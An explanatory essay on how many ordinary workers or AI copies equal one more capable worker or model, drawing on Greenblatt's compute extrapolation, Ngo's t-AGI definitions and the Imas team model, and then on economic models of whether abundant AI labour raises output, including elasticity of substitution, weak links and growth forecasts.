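Skill can be measured as a number of workers when better workers are simply faster. Three of the insurer's average clerks settle as many claims as two of its best, so 1.5 average clerks match one of the best. This number is the exchange rate between quality and quantity. Researchers disagree about whether harder work has such a rate. If it does and the rate is low, an AI company could make up for mediocre models by buying chips to run more copies. Counting copies leaves out most of the capability gap if the rate is very high.

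### Three kinds of work

Suppose that skill in a profession follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve. A worker one standard deviation above the median outranks 84% of colleagues, and about one worker in 3.5 million is at least five standard deviations above the median.

When the output of separate workers can be added together, as with claims, even an extraordinary worker may be worth only a few ordinary ones. If each standard deviation raises output by 20%, a worker five standard deviations above the median, one of the best in a profession of millions, produces 1.2^5, or about 2.5, times as much as a median worker.

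Suppose the same worker is an architect who enters a competition with one winner, and that the quality of a design depends only on the architect's skill. A rival team needs someone just as good. Even if it recruits about 3.5 million architects at random, it has only a 63% chance of finding one. Recruiting more architects helps only because they differ in skill, since 3.5 million copies of one median architect would all submit a median design. Copies of an AI system vary somewhat, because such systems usually generate text partly at random, but they may vary much less than people do.

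When one mistake can ruin a project, a small difference in reliability matters more the longer the project is. Suppose a project has 50 steps. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 60.5% of projects, while one who gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5%. The better worker is only 1.1 times as reliable at each step, but over 50 steps that becomes 1.1^50, so it takes about 117 of the less reliable workers to finish as many projects. With 10 steps it would take fewer than three, and with 100 steps about 14,000.

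| How the work combines | The better worker | Ordinary workers needed | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output adds up | 5 standard deviations above the median | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Only the best attempt counts | 5 standard deviations above the median | 3.5 million | 6.5 |
| 50 steps must all succeed | 99% reliable per step, against 90% | 117 | 2.1 |

The claims worker and the architect have the same skill relative to their colleagues, yet their exchange rates differ by a factor of about a million. The rate for long projects also depends on supervision. If someone can spot each mistake at once and have the worker repeat the step, the less reliable worker needs 1.11 attempts per step on average and the better one needs 1.01, so the exchange rate falls from 117 to 1.1.

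### How wide the human range is

The 20% figure in the first example is an assumption, but some evidence supports it. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with a true zero, such as running, and often found only a twofold to threefold difference. Those extremes are about six standard deviations apart, which implies a gain of 12% to 20% per standard deviation. On this view the human range is narrow, as it is on the scales of intelligence drawn by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their scales place a village idiot and Einstein close together, with a chimpanzee far below them and plenty of room above.

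Others think the range of human ability is wide, because a median person can contribute nothing to theoretical physics or research mathematics. They also point out that computer programs took years or decades to go from matching weak human players to matching the best at checkers, chess and Go. The argument from physics and mathematics is partly circular. People call a problem hard when only the best can solve it, so the best would stand out on such problems even if the range were narrow.

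In chess, the size of a skill gap depends on how one measures it. On one rough estimate, a player who moves almost at random has an Elo rating near zero, the median player has about 1,000 and Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, has about 2,850. The gap between Carlsen and the median is less than twice the gap between the median and the bottom in rating points, but more than 100 times as large in odds of winning. The median player is a 300-to-1 favourite over the weakest, while Carlsen is a 42,000-to-1 favourite over the median. The formula that converts ratings to odds is unreliable for gaps this large, and even a reliable one wouldn't show how many median players working together could beat Carlsen.

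Small differences in basic abilities can produce large differences in achievement. If a scientist's output is the product of five abilities, and each varies threefold across the profession, output can vary 243-fold. Steve Newman describes a similar mechanism in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay about AI that is only modestly better than people. A programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long on each needs four times as long to finish. Large projects have more than two levels of planning, so the differences compound further.

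Newman illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One way to find how far the fly travels is to add up its ever-shorter trips, which takes five steps and a formula for an infinite series. A shorter way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Someone who sees the shorter way may finish many times sooner without being faster at arithmetic, and those who miss it may never finish.

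Newman couldn't say whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The figure would be nearer three if progress comes from many small successes that each take routine work, and nearer a thousand if researchers often miss breakthroughs that their existing data would support. He also suspected that the advantage shrinks as problems become more open-ended. Computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplication and by much less at chess, and when he wrote they were still behind at software engineering. AI has since improved greatly at coding, so that part of the pattern was temporary, but there could still be a limit at a higher level of ability.

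Some writers go further and argue that enough ordinary workers can always replace a better one. They regard humans as universal learners, able to grasp anything given enough time, notes and computers, so a better mind would only be faster. Critics ask whether this is true of a person with an IQ of 80 and, if not, at what level it becomes true. The argument also matters less for economics than it seems to, because the number of workers needed could be finite but far more than any economy could hire, such as 10^20.

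### Greenblatt's extrapolation

Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025) models quality separately from quantity and extends both beyond the human range. The model starts when AI can do all of an AI company's research, so that removing all but five or ten people would slow progress by less than 5%. His median guess is that better algorithms would then raise effective compute by six orders of magnitude in one year. He divides each tenfold gain among more copies, higher speed and better quality.

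| | Each tenfold gain | At the start | After six tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3 times as many | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed | 1.25 times as fast | 50 times human speed | 200 times human speed |
| Copies × speed | 3.75 times as much | 1 million workers | 4 billion workers |
| Quality by rank | 20 times better | 10th-best human AI researcher | 7 orders of magnitude beyond the best |
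| Quality by standard deviation | 1.2 more | 0.5 below the best human AI researcher | 6.7 above the best |

Greenblatt calculates the starting speed by multiplying four advantages: a factor of three for working all hours without tiring, five for faster thinking, two for better coordination and two for switching between cheap and expensive models as the work requires. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50. He rounds the later figures up and arrives at 4 billion workers, but the exact multipliers would give 2.8 billion.

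A tenfold gain in rank means, for example, moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th. Greenblatt extends the scale past first place by imagining multiple Earths, so the best engineer on ten Earths is one tenfold step ahead of the best on ours. In fields other than AI research, the systems he describes start lower, at about 100th place, and end up as good as the best person on a million Earths.

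The version based on standard deviations produces much better systems from the same compute. In a profession of 2 million people, the best is about five standard deviations above the median. The best person on 500 such Earths would be about six above it, and the best on 400,000 Earths about seven. Greenblatt's systems end up about 11 above the median, a level that would take about 3 × 10^21 Earths to reach. He thinks real human variation stops at around seven to nine standard deviations, so no number of real people would include anyone that able. The two versions differ by 15 orders of magnitude in the number of Earths, although their starting points are nearly the same.

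Greenblatt thinks ranks may be more accurate near the top of the human range, but he prefers standard deviations beyond it because of Go. The best Go program that one could train with 10^25 operations would have perhaps three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human. He expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Ranks would predict a smaller advantage if the increase in compute were near three orders of magnitude.

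Neither version gives the number of ordinary workers that one of these systems equals. If output adds up and each standard deviation raises it by a compounding 20%, a system 11 standard deviations above the median does the work of 7.4 median workers. The 4 billion systems would then equal 30 billion median workers, or 0.9 orders of magnitude more than the world's employed population. If only the best attempt counts, one system would match the best of about 5 × 10^27 people. Quality therefore adds less than one order of magnitude under the first rule and almost 28 under the second, so the number of ordinary workers that the systems in Greenblatt's scenario equal depends mostly on the type of work.

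The type of work also affects how best to use the compute. Many algorithmic improvements make AI cheaper or faster without making it more capable. Greenblatt has since estimated that a company aiming only for quality would gain 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per tenfold gain, instead of 1.2. Over six tenfold gains, the company would add at most another 1.2 standard deviations and give up a 4,000-fold increase in labour. That would be a bad choice for an insurer with claims to settle, but it might suit a company that needs one exceptional idea.

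### The evidence for one standard deviation

Greenblatt bases his figure of about one standard deviation per tenfold gain mainly on exam results. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose by 0.5 human standard deviations on the SAT college-entrance test, 1.2 on the LSAT law-school test and 1.9 on advanced-placement calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about one standard deviation on programming contests and a mathematics competition. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar step from o1-preview to o1.

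Two weaker comparisons give higher figures. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger (about 12% by volume) score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase is about 20 such steps, which implies six standard deviations of IQ. Greenblatt reduces this to about three if a larger model also needs proportionally more training data. The calculation extends a small difference between people to brains ten times as large, and assumes that size itself causes the higher scores. The other comparison uses the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which went from roughly the world's 1,000th-best player to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. That suggests about four standard deviations per tenfold gain, but progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast.

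These comparisons explain why Greenblatt's estimate is 1.2 and not 1, but the estimate is based mostly on the exam results. Exams test individuals on short questions, so they are a poor guide to how much better a research scientist becomes. The proposal that a tenfold gain in effective compute equals 50 IQ points implies a gain of 3.3 standard deviations, nearly three times Greenblatt's figure.

His second method extrapolates from people's jobs. Suppose AI takes two years at the ordinary pace to go from matching the median employee of an AI company to matching the best few. If full automation then produced five years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, AI would advance by 2.5 more gaps of that size. At three standard deviations per gap, that is 7.5 standard deviations, close to the 7.2 from the first method. But if AI had already been speeding up research while it crossed the first gap,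 crossing it might have taken three years' worth of ordinary progress. AI would then advance by 1.7 more gaps, or about five standard deviations.

Greenblatt acknowledges that the model is speculative and says that the estimate of about one standard deviation has "huge error bars". He doesn't expect returns to quality to vanish just above the best human, because the best researchers at AI companies seem to accomplish far more than the median researcher, but returns could fall sharply a little further on. AI may also be far better than experts at some parts of a job long before it matches them at the whole job, which makes a single distance from the human range misleading. He still expects the final 4 billion workers to outcompete the whole world at thinking, and gives them a 50% chance of transforming technology within a year as much as factories that build things atom by atom would.

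### Groups of people as the yardstick

Comparing AI directly with a group avoids the need for an exchange rate. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used two reference levels. A system reaches the human baseline when its intellectual ability matches that of a typical adult with today's tools and information, and the civilization baseline when it matches the combined ability of everyone alive today. These levels are almost ten orders of magnitude apart if abilities add up across people. In chess, however, the combined ability of 8 billion people may not be much greater than that of a few grandmasters.

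*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to part of the book, reports a related objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He argued that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. A system could therefore be far above the civilization baseline on intellectual tests but less far above it in what it can accomplish.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) specifies both the size of the human group an AI is compared with and how long the group works. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with broadly human-level ability. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short text, a one-day AGI would review scientific papers and negotiate deals, and a one-month AGI would carry out plans such as founding a startup.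 A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

The time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. A commenter on Ngo's post had spent a month or two working out the principles of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. They argued that inventing such concepts is much harder for AI than summarizing a 10,000-page book, though a person might need a month for either. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but thought the gaps would be shorter than one would otherwise expect. He also thought AI would be able to produce a passable summary long before it could match one that took an expert a month.

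Ngo doesn't specify how much computing the AI may use, because he expects most systems that can do a task at all to need only a tiny share of the world's computers. His test therefore measures the quality of the work, regardless of how many copies of the AI do it. Neither his definitions nor Bostrom's measure how far ahead the winner is. A system could beat 8 billion people at chess by playing slightly better than their best team, but to beat them at settling claims it would have to settle more than all of them combined.

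### Varied teams and identical copies

A group's strength also depends on who is in it. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind, models firms that can hire people, run copies of an AI system, or do both. It assumes that people have different strengths, while copies of one AI system share strengths and gaps.

In their example, a firm has to write code and documentation. Coders have skill 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

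competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

Under this formula, competence depends more on the weaker skill, so a coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining skills "mosaic intelligence". Twelve specialists produce 59.5 units in single-skill firms and 165.3 in mixed ones, with no change in their individual skills.

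An AI system with skill 3 at both tasks would beat every specialist in an individual test, by 3 to 1.8. But a team of its copies would still average 3 at each task, so a mixed human team of the same size would produce two-thirds more if both teams coordinated equally well. A test of individuals would therefore rank the AI above every person in a market where human teams outproduce AI teams. For the same reason, an exchange rate based on one median worker can be wrong for a team of workers with different skills.

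The model predicts that firms will employ no people if AI beats every possible human mix on every skill and a copy costs no more than the lowest wage people would accept. Even an AI that loses to mixed teams can reduce their pay. In the paper's example, its arrival cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90, though none of them loses a job.

Imas and colleagues treat coordination as a separate skill. Output per worker is

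competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c − 1)

where m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker peaks at a certain size. That size is six workers when c is 0.75, the figure for coders and writers. If c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker.

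The example also includes two coordinators, who have a skill of 1 at both tasks but a coordination of 0.97. They would come last on a test of individuals, and each would produce about 2.3 units alone. Adding both to the twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, or by more than eight units per coordinator. A count of equivalent workers does not capture that someone who is below average at every ordinary task can add several times their solo output to a team's total.

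Copies of an AI system could coordinate better than people because they share the same training and can pass on their complete notes, but so far they seem to do worse. Imas and colleagues cite early experiments by Toby Ord in which a team's output rises with its size to the power of 0.48 to 0.68. At those rates, producing ten times as much as one copy takes about 30 to 120 copies. Imas and colleagues caution that this ignores the value of finishing sooner. They also cite a 2025 result in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39% to 70%, so on such tasks more copies of the weaker system would widen the gap.

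The model is a set of illustrations, and the authors admit that their formula is a little ad hoc. The model's main assumption about AI may also be too strict. The authors' framework allows for specialized models, and a company could build a mixed team from different models or train copies of one model for different jobs. Human teams would then lose some of their advantage from variety, though how much would depend on how different the models' weaknesses are.

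### An experiment on the exchange rate

Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output changes with the number of identical AI copies when each copy has the same amount of computing. They also suggest comparing generations of models with the total computing held constant. Researchers could combine these tests to measure the exchange rate. They would give the same tasks to one copy of a newer model and to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an older one. The rate for each task would be the size of the team that performs as well as the newer copy. If the teams' results level off below the newer copy's, no number of older copies is enough.

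The tasks would have to include separate jobs, contests where a judge keeps only the best entry, and long projects where each step depends on the last. Researchers could run the long projects with and without a checker who catches mistakes, to see whether the rate falls as steeply as from 117 to 1.1. They could also swap some of the identical copies for models from other companies. If the mixed teams do better with the same amount of computing and similar average skill, the gain comes from variety rather than from the number of models.

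A rate between two AI models may not hold between people, so teams of median professionals and individual top professionals would need to attempt the same tasks. These human trials would be expensive, and even a thousand participants would be far fewer than the 3.5 million in the architects' example. Repeating the AI trials as models pass the best humans would show whether the rate keeps rising beyond that level, where Greenblatt's two versions differ most.

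## Whether more labour yields proportionally more output

An exchange rate between AI systems and people would give the size of the AI workforce, but not how much it could produce. A thousand times as many claims clerks can settle a thousand times as many claims only if customers file that many and inspectors can visit a thousand times as many flooded houses. Economists disagree about how far such shortages would hold back output if thinking became that plentiful. Much depends on how easily plentiful labour can replace whatever stays scarce, and on whether machines could produce the scarce inputs too.

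### One increase in labour, many increases in output

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages fall by 1% relative to the cost of other inputs. If firms respond by using 2% more labour relative to those inputs, the elasticity is 2, and if they use only half a percent more, it is 0.5. A constant-elasticity production function keeps this number the same however much labour there is:

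Y = (0.6 × L^ρ + 0.4 × X^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, L is labour, X is everything else (machines, buildings, land, energy) and σ is the elasticity. L, X and Y all start at 1, and labour starts with 60% of income. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^0.6 × X^0.4, the type of function that Hanson used in his 1998 growth model. The table shows how output changes when labour rises a thousandfold.

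| Elasticity | Output with other inputs fixed | Gain in orders of magnitude | Output with other inputs up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 55 |
| 1 | 63 | 1.8 | 158 |
| Perfect substitution | 600 | 2.8 | 604 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the labour term shrinks to 0.6/1,000 and output is 1/(0.0006 + 0.4), or about 2.5. A millionfold increase in labour would also give about 2.5, because the other inputs limit output. The same thousandfold increase in labour can therefore raise output by 2.8 orders of magnitude or by less than half of one, depending on the elasticity.

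Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law, from Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on parallel processors. If a fraction f of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can go at most 1/f times as fast. Suppose a clerk takes an hour to settle a claim and spends 24 minutes of it on the phone with the customer, so f is 0.4. If software did all the paperwork instantly, the clerk could settle 2.5 claims an hour. This limit is the same as in the table because the production function with an elasticity of 0.5 has the same form as Amdahl's law.

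Both calculations depend on what has to stay fixed. A record of the clerk's day shows how long the calls take now, but not how much they could be shortened. If the insurer halved their length, the limit would double to five claims an hour.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) argue that the elasticity is low and the limits are tight. They treat production as a set of essential tasks, each done by either people or machines. Because every task is essential, the scarcest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, although most of its other parts worked.

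They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value they prefer. About two thirds of GDP is paid to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume for illustration that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by about 19% at 0.3, or less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

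Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19% from a later essay by Jones, but in that essay AI replaces half of all inputs. By the formula, this would raise GDP by 19% with an elasticity of 0.2 and by 35% with an elasticity of 0.3.

These figures don't account for displaced workers moving into other jobs. In the example where office work makes up a third of GDP, if the office workers took up the remaining jobs and doubled the labour available there, the same model would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. That is still small for infinite productivity in all office work, but the estimate depends on how easily people can retrain as well as on the elasticity.

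Computing is the main historical example. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, though nobody is 100 million times as productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, so it multiplied by only about 2.7 in the half century when this one input grew 100-million-fold. One reason is that someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate.

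Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that the productivity of machines grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. In their simulation of the future, if automation continues at the historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

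In a faster scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at more than 4% a year, about twice the historical rate, and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In slides presented in May 2026, five weeks after that version of the paper, Jones raised the 2040 figure to 13%.

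The automation figures are the weakest part of the evidence, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If automation proceeded at half the reported pace, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The formula for infinite productivity doesn't use these figures, so the small gains from automating software or office work don't depend on them.

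### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu reach a similar limit with a different argument in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work can be done remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching even though they require a lot of thought. AI can replace people easily in the first sector and much less easily in the second.

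If the two sectors complement each other, each addition to intelligence raises output by less than the one before, and the gains eventually level off, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. For example, a better recipe helps a cook only up to a point, and better teaching materials still need a teacher and a room. Kording and Marinescu take the elasticity between the sectors from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing, which Jones and Tonetti give as 0.5 to 0.7. In the worked case, output reaches between 2.5 and 7.1 times its starting level over that range.

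In one simulation, the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, increasing a thousandfold in five years. If the sectors are complements, wages keep rising until some time after AI has replaced every worker in the intelligence sector, then level off. In another simulation, AI capital doubles every two years and the sectors are substitutes. Wages rise, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs, and later grow without limit.

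Kording and Marinescu's evidence for saturation is indirect. They cite research showing that people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful, that additional researchers contribute less to science, and that pupils learned less in remote classes during the pandemic. The first two findings concern differences among people, which are small compared with a thousandfold increase in machine labour. The third shows that physical classrooms mattered with the software of 2020. Kording and Marinescu describe many of their parameter values as illustrative, and they say that pessimists about growth assume complements while optimists assume substitutes.

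### When machines can make the scarce inputs

The tight limits all come from holding something fixed. If the other inputs in the worked case also rise a thousandfold, output rises a thousandfold whatever the elasticity. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and it is a standard assumption because a country could in principle duplicate each of its factories and staff the copies with equally skilled workers. A low elasticity then affects only how closely the other inputs have to keep up with labour. Increasing those inputs tenfold over a decade would take growth of 26% a year, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it would raise the output gain from 2.5-fold to 25-fold.

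Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this argument. They define explosive growth as world output rising in one year to at least 30% above its previous peak, and they think the odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by 2100 are about even. Besides their calculation of what a digital worker would cost, they use a standard model of research:

Y = A × K^β

K is everything that people can build with saved output, which now includes workers, and A is technology. Better technology raises output, more output pays for more research, and research improves technology. Ideas become harder to find as technology advances, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for how strongly technology responds to extra research in the American economy. With that estimate, growth keeps accelerating if β is above 0.68. Inputs that nobody can build, such as land, could therefore account for almost a third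 of production without preventing the acceleration.

But this form of the model keeps β constant, which assumes an elasticity of 1 between land and everything else. With a lower elasticity, land would take a growing share of income as other inputs multiplied, and β would eventually fall below 0.68. Suppose land and other irreplaceable inputs earn 5% of income and the elasticity is 0.5. With technology fixed, output could rise at most twentyfold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, and a tenfold rise would require nineteen times as much of everything else. At 30% growth a year, output would take about nine years to rise tenfold, so land could prevent a thousandfold increase but still allow several years of explosive growth.

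Erdil and Besiroglu similarly complain that their critics often name a bottleneck without estimating how much growth it would allow. They also consider a one-off jump in output if AI automated most tasks within a few years. They regard regulation as a serious obstacle, though they think it would need lasting cooperation between governments.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the whole loop in three parts. The first calculates how much effective compute a given investment in chips and research would buy. The second calculates how many tasks AI can then do and how many digital workers are available for each. The third converts this work into output, some of which pays for more AI. Users can set the strength of the bottlenecks, including the cost of expanding factories quickly and a fixed input such as land. They can also choose whether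 displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining jobs or leave the labour force for good.

GATE is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting growth. It leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI and the supply of training data, and it assumes that the list of tasks never changes. It also assumes that a planner chooses every investment to maximize the long-run value of people's consumption, which real investors don't do.

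Economists and AI optimists disagree partly about which of these loops to include in their models. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model because innovation in it improves all tasks generically, although companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that investors can accumulate. He also points out that the model has no separate process by which AI improves itself. He admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

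Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer require human labour. It forecasts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then become the main limits. The argument is right about the human bottleneck, but the elasticity would still affect how much an energy shortage held back output. The robot forecast is less well supported than the economic reasoning, since it rests largely on AI's progress at cognitive tasks and a few results in robot dexterity.

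Although the two sides' forecasts differ, growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model too if machines eventually do every task. But if people must always do 5% of tasks, and their work on those tasks stays the same, making machines infinitely productive at the other 95% multiplies output by only 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. The dispute is therefore largely about how soon machines could do the last few tasks, such as rewiring an old building or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight.

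### Output that grows with computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies what happens after machines can do those tasks as well. He assumes that any piece of work can be done with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He counts the energy and machinery needed for physical work as part of that supply.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else the value of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay the same while the economy grows. He suggests the arts, hospitality and customer support as possible examples. As computing power becomes plentiful, automating all the bottleneck work becomes worthwhile, though people may continue to do some of the supplementary work.

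Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of planning and digging. If only planning is automated, more computers soon stop helping because people can't dig any faster. If computers can direct machines to dig as well, the economy can divide extra computing power between the two tasks, and twice as much computing power pays for twice as much of both. Leaving aside supplementary work done only by people, output becomes

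Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is computing power, H is the computing power that would be needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit. The result doesn't depend on the elasticity between planning and digging, since both can grow together. Before full automation people and computers multiply each other's output, but afterwards their contributions simply add up. Output then grows as fast as computing power in the long run, and Restrepo finds no growth to infinity in a finite time, even when AI also does the research.

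Output is proportional to computing power only when Q is much larger than H. If they are equal, doubling Q raises output by half. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and one person's at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the low end of that range, 8 billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10^24 operations a second, so today's computers would add only about a hundredth of a percent. The chip stock projected for the end of 2026 would add more, but its equivalent of about 80 million brains, at 10^15 operations a second each, is still only 1% of the human total. If peak capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the human total in about five years.

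From that point, a thousandfold increase in computing power would raise output about 500-fold. Once the machines' share far exceeded the human one, output would grow almost in proportion to computing power. People who quote large multiples usually have this result in mind. But Restrepo reaches this conclusion by assuming that AI can do all the bottleneck work and that computing, energy and machinery can grow together forever. If land or some other input stayed fixed, output could again reach a ceiling.

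### Evidence on the elasticity

Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies, 0.4 to 0.5 from Young in 2025, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval for manufacturing. At these values, a thousandfold increase in labour in the worked case would multiply output by between 1.5 and 7.1. Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity between tasks is lower still, because the estimates for capital and labour also include the effect of firms changing which tasks they automate in response to prices.

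The share of income going to computers also suggests that the elasticity is low, at least for computers that needed people to tell them what to do. When an input gets cheaper, its share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The share of American business income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to about 3.0% even though computing became far cheaper.

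AI might differ from the older machines that these data cover. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, notes that published estimates are for traditional capital, not AI. The estimates also come from changes far smaller than a thousandfold. If a firm hires slightly fewer workers when wages rise, that is little evidence of what it would do if labour were almost free.

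*AI and Scale* (2026) suggests that the elasticity between AI and labour could change as AI spreads. Its model of computer vision includes the fixed cost of training a system as well as the cost of running it, so large firms automate first. The model projects that automation will reach 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, by 2035, while the elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1. If other kinds of AI follow this pattern, extrapolating from early gains will overstate later ones.

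Estimates conflict most for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from AI companies to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace computing power in improving algorithms. When it measures total computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, so more researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When it counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its best models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

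If the estimate is zero, a thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same number of experiments would make no faster progress once experiments were the scarce input. The second estimate differs because frontier models keep growing. If each becomes ten times as large, a company needs ten times the computing power to run as many full-scale tests. Which estimate is better depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments to improve large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of computing power to run AI researchers or train their successors could also slow AI's improvement of AI.

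### Forecasts and ways to test them

AI Frontiers collected forecasts of added annual growth that range from 0.1% to 30%. It attributes the spread to disagreements over which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions let firms use it, and whether it can automate discovery. The forecasts below also differ in dates and in what they measure.

| Forecast | Effect of AI on growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.71% more productivity after ten years, or about 0.07 points a year |
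| OECD | About 0.5 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones, fast scenario | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |
| Korinek's highest scenario | Growth of 18% a year |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

Korinek's highest figure, growth of 18% a year, is about 250 times Acemoglu's when both are expressed as annual rates. AI Frontiers gives the ratio as 25 because it compares Korinek's annual rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total. Even so, a decade of growth at 18% a year would make the economy only 5.2 times as large, a gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude.

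The elasticity explains only part of this range. The economist Daron Acemoglu gets a small figure mainly because he expects AI to affect tasks worth about 5% of output. He thinks it will struggle with work such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where success is hard to verify and depends on context. Anton Korinek instead thinks that tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will gradually manage harder ones. If Acemoglu is right about which tasks AI will affect, growth will be modest even with an elasticity near 1.

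AI Frontiers proposes using wages as a test. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and electricians remain well paid, AI is automating only the easier tasks. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is automating harder tasks too. Adoption in hospitals and other regulated workplaces would show whether institutions are becoming less resistant to AI. For research, the test is whether discoveries start to rise with computing power instead of with the number of scientists. In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics, since wage gaps weren't narrowing and American patents per researcher showed no clear change, but it warned that such effects could take years to appear.

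The share of income that goes to computers would be another useful indicator. If it keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, AI is probably behaving like earlier information technology. A rise that lasts longer than the one in the late 1990s, which reversed, would suggest larger gains, either because computers substitute for people more easily than before or because they have taken over more tasks.

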